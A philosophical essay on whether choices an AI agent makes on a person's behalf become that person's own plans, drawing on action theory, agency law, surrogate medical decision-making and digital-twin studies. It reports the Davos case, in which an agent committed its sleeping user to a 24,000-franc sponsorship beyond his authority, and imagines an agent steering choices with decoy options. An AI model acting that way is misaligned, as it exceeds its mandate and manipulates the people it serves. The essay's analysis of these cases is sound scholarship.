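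Another project shows how an accuracy figure can mislead. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks and published the answers so that others could build twins from them. Their scoring gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six, so it scores 0.83. People scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins scored 71.7%, or about 88% of that benchmark.

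Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the same people and their twins 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. The twins, built from hours of personal data, scored 0.748, almost the same as twins that knew only 14 demographic facts (0.746). A model told nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins did somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom on a given question, but the correlation was only about 0.20. A twin can score well by answering as most people would. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same pattern for personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to the population average and only a few results, mostly from GPT-4, looked specific to the person.

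Park and colleagues checked for this problem. Simulations given only a person's demographics agreed with a generic simulation, based on no particular person, 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations given the interview and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64%. So individual prediction is possible, though this result came from questions about attitudes, and the interviews gave some basis for answering many of them. Only a study of actual bookings could show whether an agent predicts guesthouse choices as well.

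### A twin that goes out and meets people

In most of these studies, a twin fills in forms. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had twins act on their owners' behalf. They used recordings of video calls between strangers who afterwards rated how much they liked each other. For 355 pairs, they built a twin of each person from that person's other calls, let the two twins have a first conversation, and compared the result with how the real people had felt after meeting.

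The simulated conversations predicted how much a pair would like each other almost as well as the transcript of the real call did, although a simple statistical model using questionnaires and past ratings did slightly better than either. But the twins were poor at judging the people they had met. When Ye and colleagues asked which of the two had liked the other more, the twins were right in 53% to 54% of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They also gave lower ratings than their owners did, about 4.4 out of 7 compared with 6.

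Giving a twin its owner's average past rating corrected the harshness but also made the twin rely on that number. When the researchers gave it someone else's average, its ratings had almost no relation to its owner's. Training the twins to talk more like their owners didn't help, and in a second round it made the predictions worse. A small model trained on how other people turn their impressions into ratings did seem to help, though the main comparison narrowly missed statistical significance.

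An agent that has absorbed Ana's history could fail in a similar way. Because she usually pays about ninety euros a night, it might find her a room at that price in a city where she would have paid more to be near her brother. It would have learned her habits without learning to judge a new case as she would. These twins ran on an open model with 27 billion parameters, so a larger model might do better.

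### Getting ten details right

An agent can get most details of a trip right and still produce an itinerary that the traveler wouldn't have made. Nobody has measured how often agents match people's travel choices, but suppose an agent matches Ana's choice on any one detail 85% of the time. If ten details are independent, all ten would match about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197). At 72.8%, the best rate that Opus 5.5 reached on survey answers, all ten would match about 4% of the time.

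In practice the matches are not independent, because how well the agent understands Ana tends to affect many details at once. For example, the agent might have the right idea of what she wants from the trip in 80% of cases, and then match each detail with probability 0.95. In the other 20% it might take her for someone who goes out every night, and match each detail with probability 0.45. The average is still 0.85 (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45), but the chance that all ten match is now about 48%, almost entirely from the cases where it understood her. If the agent always matched either every detail or none, the figure would be 85%.

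The choices also depend on one another. If the agent picks a different district from the one Ana would have picked, it is unlikely to choose the same breakfast café, and perhaps it shouldn't try. She is better off with a good café near the guesthouse the agent picked than with her preferred one forty minutes away. Counting matches treats the café as a second mistake, even though it is a sensible choice given the district.

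The same arithmetic applies to people. Participants in Park and colleagues' study gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. If each answer changed independently of the others, only about one person in ten would repeat all of their answers to ten questions. Some answers change because of carelessness, and others because the person has changed their mind. But nobody thinks the later answer is any less the person's own.

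This is a serious problem for the matching test. Ana might have picked the guesthouse on the hill if she had chosen on Tuesday, and the one by the river if she had chosen on Thursday. Either would have been her own choice. Her September decisions don't get their standing from matching what she would have decided on another evening, so a match can hardly give the agent's decisions the same standing.

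A defender could require only that the agent pick something Ana *might* have picked, given her ends and policies. Both guesthouses would then pass. This looser test is fairer to the agent, and it matches how people judge a friend who has chosen a restaurant for them. But when several options pass, the choice among them has to be made on some other basis, because Ana's ends and policies can't narrow it further.

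### Picking between soup cans

In their 1977 article *Picking and Choosing*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which is selecting something because you prefer it, from picking. A person has to pick when she can't have both options, is indifferent between them, and would rather have either one than neither. Their example is a shopper who wants a can of soup and takes one from a shelf of identical cans, with no reason to prefer it to the others. They compared a person who is picking to a chance device.

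If two rooms in the same guesthouse have the same price, view and bed, Ana has to pick one arbitrarily. She may have a habit, such as taking the first one listed, and a model could learn it and predict her pick perfectly. But the habit doesn't reflect what she values, and she loses nothing if the agent picks the other room. A coin flip could settle this part of the plan as well as her later self would, so an AI agent certainly can.

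Other choices leave a person without a favourite for a different reason. Suppose Ana has one free Saturday in Lisbon. Her brother wants to drive her to the village where their grandmother was born, and the conference has a Saturday workshop where she could present her work. Her plan from March supports both, since she is going to Lisbon to see her brother and attend the conference. Her policy of putting evenings with him ahead of conference dinners doesn't cover a whole day or her own presentation. After thinking it over, she can't say that either is better.

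She isn't indifferent, though. If the two options were equal to her, any small extra would settle her choice, but when the organisers offer free lunch as well, she is as torn as before. Bratman says a basic feature of values that can't be compared is that they may remain so even when you add a further consideration to one side.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that many such options are comparable after all. She calls them *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She also argues that someone whose reasons don't settle the choice between a career in law and one in philosophy can *commit* to one, which gives them a new reason for it. They can also drift into one without committing to it, for instance because the application was easier.

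If Chang is right, an agent can't predict Ana's commitment from her reasons, because she commits only once those reasons have run out. The agent could register Ana for the workshop, but it couldn't make that commitment for her any more than a coin toss could. People who toss a coin in such cases still do the committing themselves after it lands. Some discover from their disappointment which option they wanted, and others accept the result and throw themselves into it.

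### The young man and the two shirts

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre describes a student who asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student could leave to join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who had lost her other son in the war and lived for the one who remained. Sartre thought no moral theory could make the choice for him, and told him that he was free and had to choose.

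Bratman asks what happens if the young man chooses to stay with his mother and later, with his values unchanged, switches to the Free French. At each moment he governs himself, because each choice rests on something he values and nothing outweighs it. But the switch breaks the connection between his earlier intention and his later conduct. Bratman calls such switching *shuffling* and thinks it makes the young man less self-governing over time, as it does the law student who changes fields when she could just as well have carried on. In his view, this is so even if the young man keeps a higher-level plan to take duties of loyalty seriously.

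Bratman also needs to explain why the young man should care about this. He explains it as he explains willpower, by saying that people aim to govern their own lives over time. At the first choice, this aim gives the young man no reason to prefer either option. Once he has chosen his mother, it gives him a reason to stay, because only staying would connect what he does now with that decision. He has this new reason even if his two values are as hard to compare as ever.

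Nefsky and Tenenbaum think there is nothing wrong with shuffling. They argue against a requirement that Bratman had proposed earlier, that if you decided to do something and have confidently believed ever since that your grounds support it, you must either do it or give up that belief. They imagine a customer choosing between a red shirt and a blue one, which he finds completely on a par. He asks for the red, then the blue, then the red again, and finally the blue. He is indecisive, but he acts throughout from a single point of view, on which the choice is a toss-up. The gap in time makes no important difference if he instead puts the red shirt on hold, goes to lunch and comes back for the blue one.

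Nefsky and Tenenbaum also doubt the comparison between one person's plans over time and people acting together. Two people who keep reaching different conclusions might seem to lack a shared point of view, but the young man has a single outlook that supports both options all along. Even if the comparison holds, they see no reason to call his switch a breakdown of self-government.

The shirt example makes Nefsky and Tenenbaum's case look easier than it is, because a customer who changes his mind at the counter has not yet done anything that depends on his first answer. By contrast, the young man's mother may have given up her job in the city because he said he would stay, and he may have turned down the friend who could have got him across the border. Nefsky and Tenenbaum could reply that these are ordinary new reasons to stay, which come from what has happened since he decided, not from the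 decision itself. That reply seems right, but it leaves open whether the decision gave him any reason to stay on the evening he made it, before anyone had acted on it.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum disagree with Bratman about what a standpoint contains. They think the young man's standpoint consists of his values and his view that neither outweighs the other, so choosing doesn't change it. Bratman counts plans as part of a person's standpoint, so when the young man decides to stay, his standpoint changes.

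If Nefsky and Tenenbaum are right, choosing the village would change what Ana does on Saturday but not her standpoint, so an agent that tossed a coin for her would deprive her of very little. On Bratman's view, choosing the village would also add to the standpoint from which she makes her next decisions, such as whether to leave the workshop's dinner early. If the agent registers her for the workshop, it settles where she will be on Saturday without adding to that standpoint. She can still adopt the plan when she reads the itinerary, and it would then become part of her standpoint, as her own choice would have.

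Bratman's view seems the better one for this Saturday, but much less convincing for the choice between two identical rooms. When two parts of a person's life compete for the same day, she and her brother later learn how she balances them partly from how she spent it, whereas nobody learns anything from which of two identical rooms she slept in.

Sartre said that if you seek advice from a priest, you have chosen that priest and already know more or less what he will tell you, so going to an adviser is a way of committing yourself. Ana could use an agent the same way if she knew its leanings, for instance by telling it to put family first whenever it can't decide. But that would be her own policy, settled before the case arose. If she doesn't know how the agent breaks ties, its choice may come from the order of the search results or from what most travellers do on a Saturday.

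An agent asked to predict a person's choice will nearly always produce a prediction, even when the person's values give no basis for one. The agent would serve Ana better by reporting that her plan and past choices support the village and the workshop equally. That takes one message, and it lets her make the decision about the trip that she might most regret not making herself.

### Deciding for patients who can't decide

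Medicine has had a version of the matching test for decades. When a patient is too ill to decide and has left no instructions that cover the case, doctors turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative. In much of American law and medical ethics, the surrogate is supposed to use *substituted judgement*, deciding as the patient would have if able to. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the surrogate decides by the patient's best interests.

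Surrogates, who make medical decisions for patients who can't, aren't very good at predicting what those patients would choose. Researchers test them by asking patients who can still answer what treatment they would want in various situations, and asking their relatives to guess the answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in 2006 and found that the guesses were right 68% of the time.

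This led Annette Rid and David Wendler to propose a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would use the stated preferences of similar patients to estimate what an incapacitated patient wants. Critics replied that a patient's own decision should not rest on a fact about other people. Nathaniel Sharadin compared the proposal to convicting a defendant on statistics alone. If 80% of women of a patient's age and religion would refuse dialysis, the prediction that she would refuse is probably right, but it has no connection with anything she thinks about dialysis.

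In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that would train a language model on the patient's own writings and records. This partly answers the objection, because the prediction would then depend on things she had said. The twin studies show that it would need careful checking, because Peng and colleagues' twins scored about the same whether they were given hundreds of personal answers or only demographics. A personalised predictor could seem tailored to the patient while mostly repeating what people of her age and religion prefer, and its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

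Even if a predictor accurately estimated whether a patient would refuse dialysis, her daughter and the doctor would still have to decide whether to withhold it. They could give the estimate great weight. They could also reasonably decide against following it, for example if the patient had told her daughter that she trusted her to decide when the time came. Some patients may want the people who love them to decide, even if those people sometimes guess wrong. Others may be torn between a longer life and a more comfortable one and never have made up their minds, so they would have no preference to predict.

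A surrogate's decision is still the surrogate's, even when it is a good one. When a daughter refuses dialysis for her mother, as her mother would have wanted, everyone involved still says that the daughter decided. Substituted judgement is a way of respecting a patient who can't choose, and it is justified only when the patient can't.

Ana is at home in September and would answer a message by the evening, so her agent can't justify choosing for her, as a surrogate does, on the grounds that she can't be asked. It predicts her choices to save her the trouble of making them, and any right it has to act on those predictions must come from her having asked it to.

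## Acting on someone's behalf and making a plan that is theirs

When Ana asked the agent to arrange her lodging, she gave it permission to book rooms for her. Once it has booked the guesthouse, the owner holds a room for Ana, the bank charges her card, and Ana has a booking in the old town. The booking does not by itself make staying there part of her plan, because the conditions for a plan to become hers are stricter than those for someone else's act to count as hers, which are fairly easy to meet.

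### How one party's act comes to count as another's

In 1810 Napoleon married Marie Louise of Austria at a ceremony in Vienna without leaving France. Her uncle, Archduke Charles, took his place at the altar. Copp (1979), in *Collective actions and secondary actions*, called such acts *secondary actions*, meaning actions that belong to one agent because of what another agent did. Copp was mainly interested in groups, such as a state, which can sign a treaty only if some person signs it.

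Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) explains how one person can act on behalf of others, starting with a spokesperson whom a group appoints unanimously and gives an exact message. The group has to authorise both her and the message, and the audience has to understand that she is speaking in that role and go along with the arrangement. When these conditions are met, her words are the group's announcement and not just a cause of it, in the way that painting a wall blue is colouring it. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* discusses a real case from March 2017, in which Barack Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, issued a statement that Obama had not ordered surveillance of any American citizen, and Obama thereby made the denial.

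Ana's agent could also act as her spokesperson. If it writes to her brother as her assistant and tells him she will take him to dinner on Thursday, Ana has told him so. If it writes from her address under her name, he doesn't know he is dealing with a proxy, so half of Ludwig's arrangement is missing, but he will still expect her to take him to dinner.

Only some of the actions a proxy performs count as the principal's own. Ludwig points out that you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. Citizens act through their representatives, but they don't vote on a bill when their legislators do. If a proxy books, buys or announces something for you, though, you have booked, bought or announced it. Choosing is less clear. Ludwig holds that an organisation makes a decision when an official with the right authority makes it, so a university admits a student when its admissions committee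 does. But a university can decide only through people acting for it, while Ana can decide for herself. If she asks a friend to pick a film for the evening, she hasn't picked it.

Ludwig makes a similar point about intention. If he gives someone power of attorney over his investments and leaves the decisions to her judgement, he counts as buying the shares she buys in his name. He is intentionally managing his investments through her, but he doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares. Napoleon had agreed to marry Marie Louise by name. If he had instead asked Charles to marry him to any suitable archduchess, he would still have been married, but he wouldn't have chosen the woman. By the same reasoning, Ana in version B intentionally arranges her lodging through the agent. She also counts as booking the guesthouse in the old town, but she doesn't intentionally book that particular one.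 The more she leaves open, the less of what she does through the agent is intentional.

Proxies can also appoint further proxies if the principal authorized them to. A travel agent built on one model might delegate the hotel search to a second model, which might delegate the payment to a third. Ana would still count as booking the room, but each delegation would move the details of the booking further from anything she had in mind.

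On the account in *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026), an AI agent would first have to qualify as a proxy. The principal transfers a limited power to act, and is the author only of what the proxy does within that power. Both parties must be capable of intention, and both must intend the authorised act, though the principal might not intend how the proxy carries it out. A proxy therefore differs from an instrument, such as a map someone uses to show a visitor where he lives.

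If AI agents can't intend anything, Ana has no proxy in this sense and has booked the guesthouse herself, using a machine. The booking would then be more directly hers, but the choice still wouldn't be, just as someone who lets a lottery terminal generate her numbers buys the ticket without choosing the numbers.

### Authority and ratification

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out the American rules for agents. Under these rules, an agent has *actual authority* for an act if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it to act that way.

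The test depends on what the principal has shown the agent. Suppose Ana hired a human assistant, then gave up on Lisbon in August and told only her brother. In September the assistant, who hasn't heard, books the guesthouse with actual authority. The booking is therefore Ana's, even though she no longer intends to go.

The second rule, *ratification*, covers acts done without authority. If a person affirms such an act afterwards, the law treats it as authorised from the start. She can affirm it in words, or by conduct that gives others good reason to think she consents, such as keeping what the agent bought. She must accept the whole transaction, so Ana couldn't keep the room and refuse to pay the price. Ratification doesn't bind her if she didn't know material facts, unless she was aware that she didn't know them.

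These rules assume an agent with beliefs. The Restatement says in its comments that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. A uniform act of 1999, which nearly every American state has enacted, lets programs form contracts with each other even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms, so a person can owe money for a room that nobody had thought about.

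There is good reason to hold Ana to the booking. The guesthouse owner can see the booking but not her intentions, and he couldn't safely turn other guests away if it lapsed whenever she had intended something else. Garcia-Godinez adds that someone who acts through an autonomous agent expects to gain from doing so and accepts the risk. Neither reason depends on Ana having intended the particular thing the agent did, so the rules can require her to pay and still leave open whether she intends to stay there.

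Payment disputes are beginning to raise the same difficulty. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, a note for company lawyers, gives the example of a consumer who asks an AI assistant to find the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair she would never have chosen. It advises keeping good records, because the hard part may be proving what she authorised. But a perfect record might show that she authorised the purchase even though she would never have chosen the shoes.

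### The sponsorship at Davos

*Acting with AI* retells a story that Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it wrote to people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

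Heyneman had authorised the agent to look for a way in, and presumably to write to people he had never heard of, since it could hardly have arranged meetings otherwise. *Acting with AI* argues that a general request like his shouldn't count as authority for a five-figure commitment, and that seems right on the Restatement's test too. A human assistant who knew what Heyneman could afford would not reasonably have believed he wanted to make such a commitment.

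He authorised more than he intended. He intended to be at Davos and to meet people there. He didn't intend the agent to write to this particular businessman, although he had allowed it to.

Heyneman's plan was even narrower in one respect, because he wanted access but had no plan for how to get it. The sponsorship filled that gap in whatever the agent was using as a plan, but it could not have filled the gap in Heyneman's own plan, because a person can't consistently plan to pay what he believes he can't pay. If the agent had proposed the sponsorship to him, Bratman's filter would have ruled it out before he compared it with other options.

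Two changes to the story show that these three things are separate. Suppose Heyneman had given the agent unlimited authority to spend. The sponsorship would then have been authorised, and *Acting with AI* accepts that he might bear part of the fault, but he would still have neither intended nor planned the deal. Now suppose he had secretly decided to buy a sponsorship for 24,000 francs, but had told the agent only to make introductions because he meant to handle the money himself. If the agent signed for exactly that sum, it would be doing what he had planned but without his authority, and he could fairly object.

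The 4,000 euros belong to him in all three ways. The agent's blunder left him with poor options, but he knew what they were and chose one.

### Adopting a choice in advance

Heyneman had made no provision for what the agent might come up with. Ana, by contrast, could resolve in March to stay wherever the agent puts her, trying to make its choice hers before the agent makes it.

Ana can intend to sleep in whatever room the agent finds, because she can predict that it will find one within her budget. One objection is that an intention settles a question, and here the agent will settle where she stays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on shared agency, Bratman answers the same objection about people acting together by saying that a person can intend something she doesn't entirely settle herself, provided she can reasonably predict the rest. For example, someone can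 intend to sunbathe this afternoon although she doesn't control the sun.

But this intention specifies very little. A diner who orders the dish of the day without knowing what it is intends to eat the dish of the day. If it turns out to be octopus, she didn't intend to eat octopus when she ordered, and she had no chance to consider that octopus upsets her stomach. Ana's intention also identifies the guesthouse only by a description. She has settled who will choose it, but until that choice is made, she can't check whether the guesthouse fits her other plans.

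Shapiro's book *Legality* (2011) gives more support to advance adoption. He thinks of laws as plans, and he argues that people can share a plan somebody else designed if they accept it, which commits them to doing their own part and not getting in the way of the others. They can also accept a plan that puts someone in charge of planning, which commits them to fitting in with decisions that person hasn't made yet. Shapiro is writing about groups and legal systems, but his point also applies to Ana and her agent. The guesthouse can be part of her plan even though the agent thought of it, just as a training schedule taken from a book is still the runner's own.

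Shapiro's planners work by guiding people, though, and nobody can follow a decision she hasn't heard of. Someone who accepts her town council's authority over parking is committed to following the rule it passed this morning, but her plans about where to park don't take account of the rule until she reads the sign. Similarly, if Ana resolves in March to accept the agent's choice, she is committed to that choice from September, but it becomes part of her planning only when she learns what it is.

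Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes an imaginary man who directs the construction of a building he can't see, only by giving orders and without getting any reports. He would need a superhuman imagination. Someone only speculating about how to build a house can leave points undecided, but "this man must settle everything in a right order". If the workers obey, he knows what the building is like because he ordered it so.

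The whole building is the director's plan, though he lays no bricks. In version B, Ana is nearly his opposite. She will carry her own bag up the hill and sleep in the bed herself, but she didn't choose the guesthouse. In version A she can say in October where she is staying because she decided it, while in version B she has to look it up. Looking something up doesn't prove that a person didn't decide it, since people check their own diaries for plans they have already settled. But Ana is learning where she will stay for the first time when she reads the agent's itinerary.

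If the director had ordered "a staircase, wherever is convenient", he would be in Ana's position about the staircase. He would have planned a building with stairs, but he would have to visit the site to find out where they were.

A defender could answer that this sets the standard too high. People walking to the shops don't intend each footstep separately, but their footsteps are still intentional. Perhaps her intention to take the trip covers the guesthouse in the same way. This works for a choice between two identical rooms, where she has no preference. But she has views on noise, hills and how far to be from her brother that affect which guesthouse she would choose. She couldn't have applied those views to this one when she formed a general intention in March, because she had never heard of it.

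### Adopting it afterwards

In September the agent sends Ana the itinerary, which has her staying six nights at a guesthouse in the old town. She finds the street on a map, sends her brother the address, and starts looking for somewhere nearby to have breakfast. By this point she intends to stay there and is planning the rest of the week around it. Apart from how the plan came about, it is hard to see what would be different if she had chosen the guesthouse herself.

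It seems a person can adopt a plan in this way only if they know what the agent chose and have a real chance to refuse it, though both conditions are open to objection.

The objection to requiring knowledge is that people commit to things they know nothing about. Ludwig notes that someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print, and that people who join a large organisation accept its structure without knowing who has power over what. If that works for a contract, Ana could presumably accept an itinerary she hasn't read by writing "fine, thanks" under it. Even in version A, she didn't know what the breakfast would be like.

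Ludwig's purpose, however, is to explain how new members come to share in authorising the people who act for them. Accepting terms without reading them is enough for that, but it isn't enough to give someone a plan. A customer who ticks the box has agreed to clause 14, but she doesn't arrange her week around it. As for the breakfast, Ana needs to know only the facts that could lead her to decide differently, given her other plans and the things she cares about. This is close to the legal idea of a material fact, except that the test is what matters to Ana's week rather than to the transaction. The bar under the bedroom window is material if she sleeps badly, but the colour of the curtains almost certainly isn't.

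She may also need to know how the choice came about. An itinerary that lists one guesthouse lets her accept or reject it. If the agent adds that it rejected a quieter place for being twelve euros over her nightly limit, she can see that the limit excluded the place she'd have preferred, and she can change the limit. She would then be making nearly the same decision as in version A.

The reason for the second condition seems to be that Ana's going along with a plan shows very little if she can't refuse it. She might be unable to refuse because the agent bought a non-refundable room or sent the itinerary an hour before her flight. But John Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with a friend he has been longing to see, and is then locked in. The man wakes, is delighted, and stays. Locke thought that he stays willingly, though he couldn't have left. Similarly, Ana might open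 the itinerary and love the guesthouse, even though it's non-refundable. It would be strange to tell her that staying there isn't really her plan just because she can't get her money back.

Locke's case shows that a plan can be someone's own even if she had no chance to refuse it. Whether it is hers depends on why she goes along with it. The man in the locked room stays because of his friend, not because of the lock. Likewise, Ana has adopted the guesthouse if she goes because it suits her, whether or not she could get a refund, but she is only putting up with it if she goes just to avoid losing the money.

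In practice an outsider can't easily tell these apart, and sometimes Ana can't either, because people are good at coming to like what they can't change. So there is still a strong case for having agents book refundable rooms and send itineraries while there is time to object. If Ana could have cancelled on any day in September and didn't, there is better reason to think the plan is hers, though this is weak evidence if she never thought about cancelling.

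### If she never looks

The agent is good at its work, and Ana has learned to leave it alone. Suppose she never opens the itinerary. In October her phone directs her from the airport to a guesthouse in the old town. She sees its name for the first time and goes in.

Ana could adopt the agent's choice of guesthouse when she arrives. At eleven at night, with a suitcase, she has little chance to do anything else, but if she is pleased when she sees the building, that may be enough. The plan to sleep there would then become hers only on arrival. Through September and the first half of October, it belonged to the agent, if it belonged to anyone.

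The delay has drawbacks for Ana whether or not she likes the place. During those six weeks, she couldn't give her brother the address, plan her evenings, or notice that the guesthouse is on the wrong side of the river from the conference. If she learns where she is staying only on arrival, she gets a bed but has had no chance to plan around it, though the agent may have done so.

Ana may never learn of many refinements, such as the agent's choice of seat 14C, a fare class, and an insurance policy that excludes scooters. Under the rules of agency, these decisions are hers, since she is the insured person and the exclusion applies to her. But she never adopted them, even though they governed what happened to her, so they could only have been part of the agent's plan. Most people would be happy never to know who chose seat 14C, but they would be less happy if the agent had promised on Ana's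 behalf that she would have dinner with her brother on Thursday. Under the same rules, she has told him she'll be there, but she doesn't intend to go because she has never heard of the dinner, and he is waiting at the restaurant.

The law leans towards saying that Ana adopts these things by choosing not to look. A person who affirms a deal while aware that she doesn't know the details can't complain about them afterwards. That is a fair rule for deciding who bears the loss, but it shows only that Ana risked getting a bad room, not that she planned to sleep in one. She may well have a higher-level plan to let the agent handle travel and live with the results, and that plan can be as settled and as much her own as any other.

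### Whether it feels like her own choice

Some people would find this too legalistic. They would say the guesthouse is part of Ana's plan if it feels to her like her own choice, and psychologists can measure that.

Kong (2026) reports in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* that researchers have rarely tried to isolate the feeling of having made a decision. Kong distinguishes three levels at which people can feel in control. They can feel that they caused an effect, that they moved their own body, or that they originated and committed themselves to a decision. Most experiments study the first. A participant presses a button, hears a tone, and either rates how much she caused it or estimates the time between the two, which tends to seem shorter when she acted voluntarily. The ratings and the time estimates often disagree, and things other than intention, such as how predictable the tone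 is, can also make the interval seem shorter. Kong wants researchers to study decisions directly now that AI systems can influence people before they act, but the article is conceptual and proposes experiments without reporting any.

A 2025 experiment comes somewhat closer to Ana's case, though it concerns essays rather than decisions about a trip. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays in three groups of 18, using ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tools, and asked whether the essays felt like their own. After the first session, 16 people in the no-tools group claimed full ownership, compared with 9 in the ChatGPT group and 6 in the search-engine group. The search-engine result is surprising, because ChatGPT can write the sentences while a search engine only finds material. With groups this small, the difference between the search-engine and ChatGPT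 groups may be chance. If it isn't, the feeling of ownership depends on something other than how much of the work a person did.

Feelings of this kind can also be wrong. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give a participant the photograph she had rejected, then asked her to explain her choice. Participants usually didn't notice the switch. They gave reasons for preferring the face they hadn't picked, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

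An agent could steer Ana's choice without sleight of hand. It could offer her the guesthouse alongside a hostel by the motorway and a suite at four times her budget, and ask which she'd like. She would choose the guesthouse and feel that she had chosen it. In a limited sense she would be right, because she saw the option and could have said no. But the agent would already have made every comparison that took any judgement. She would feel the same if it had shown her the three best places in the old town, although she would then have done much more of the choosing.

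Ana can also lack the feeling about a choice she made herself. In version A, she might book the guesthouse late one evening between errands and feel in October as if somebody else had done it. She would still have decided on it, for reasons she could work out if she tried.

Bratman's theory suggests that we can tell whether the guesthouse is part of her plan by what she does. If it is, she arranges the week around it and doesn't reconsider just because a friend mentions a nicer place. She can do both even if the agent made the choice and she feels nothing in particular about it.
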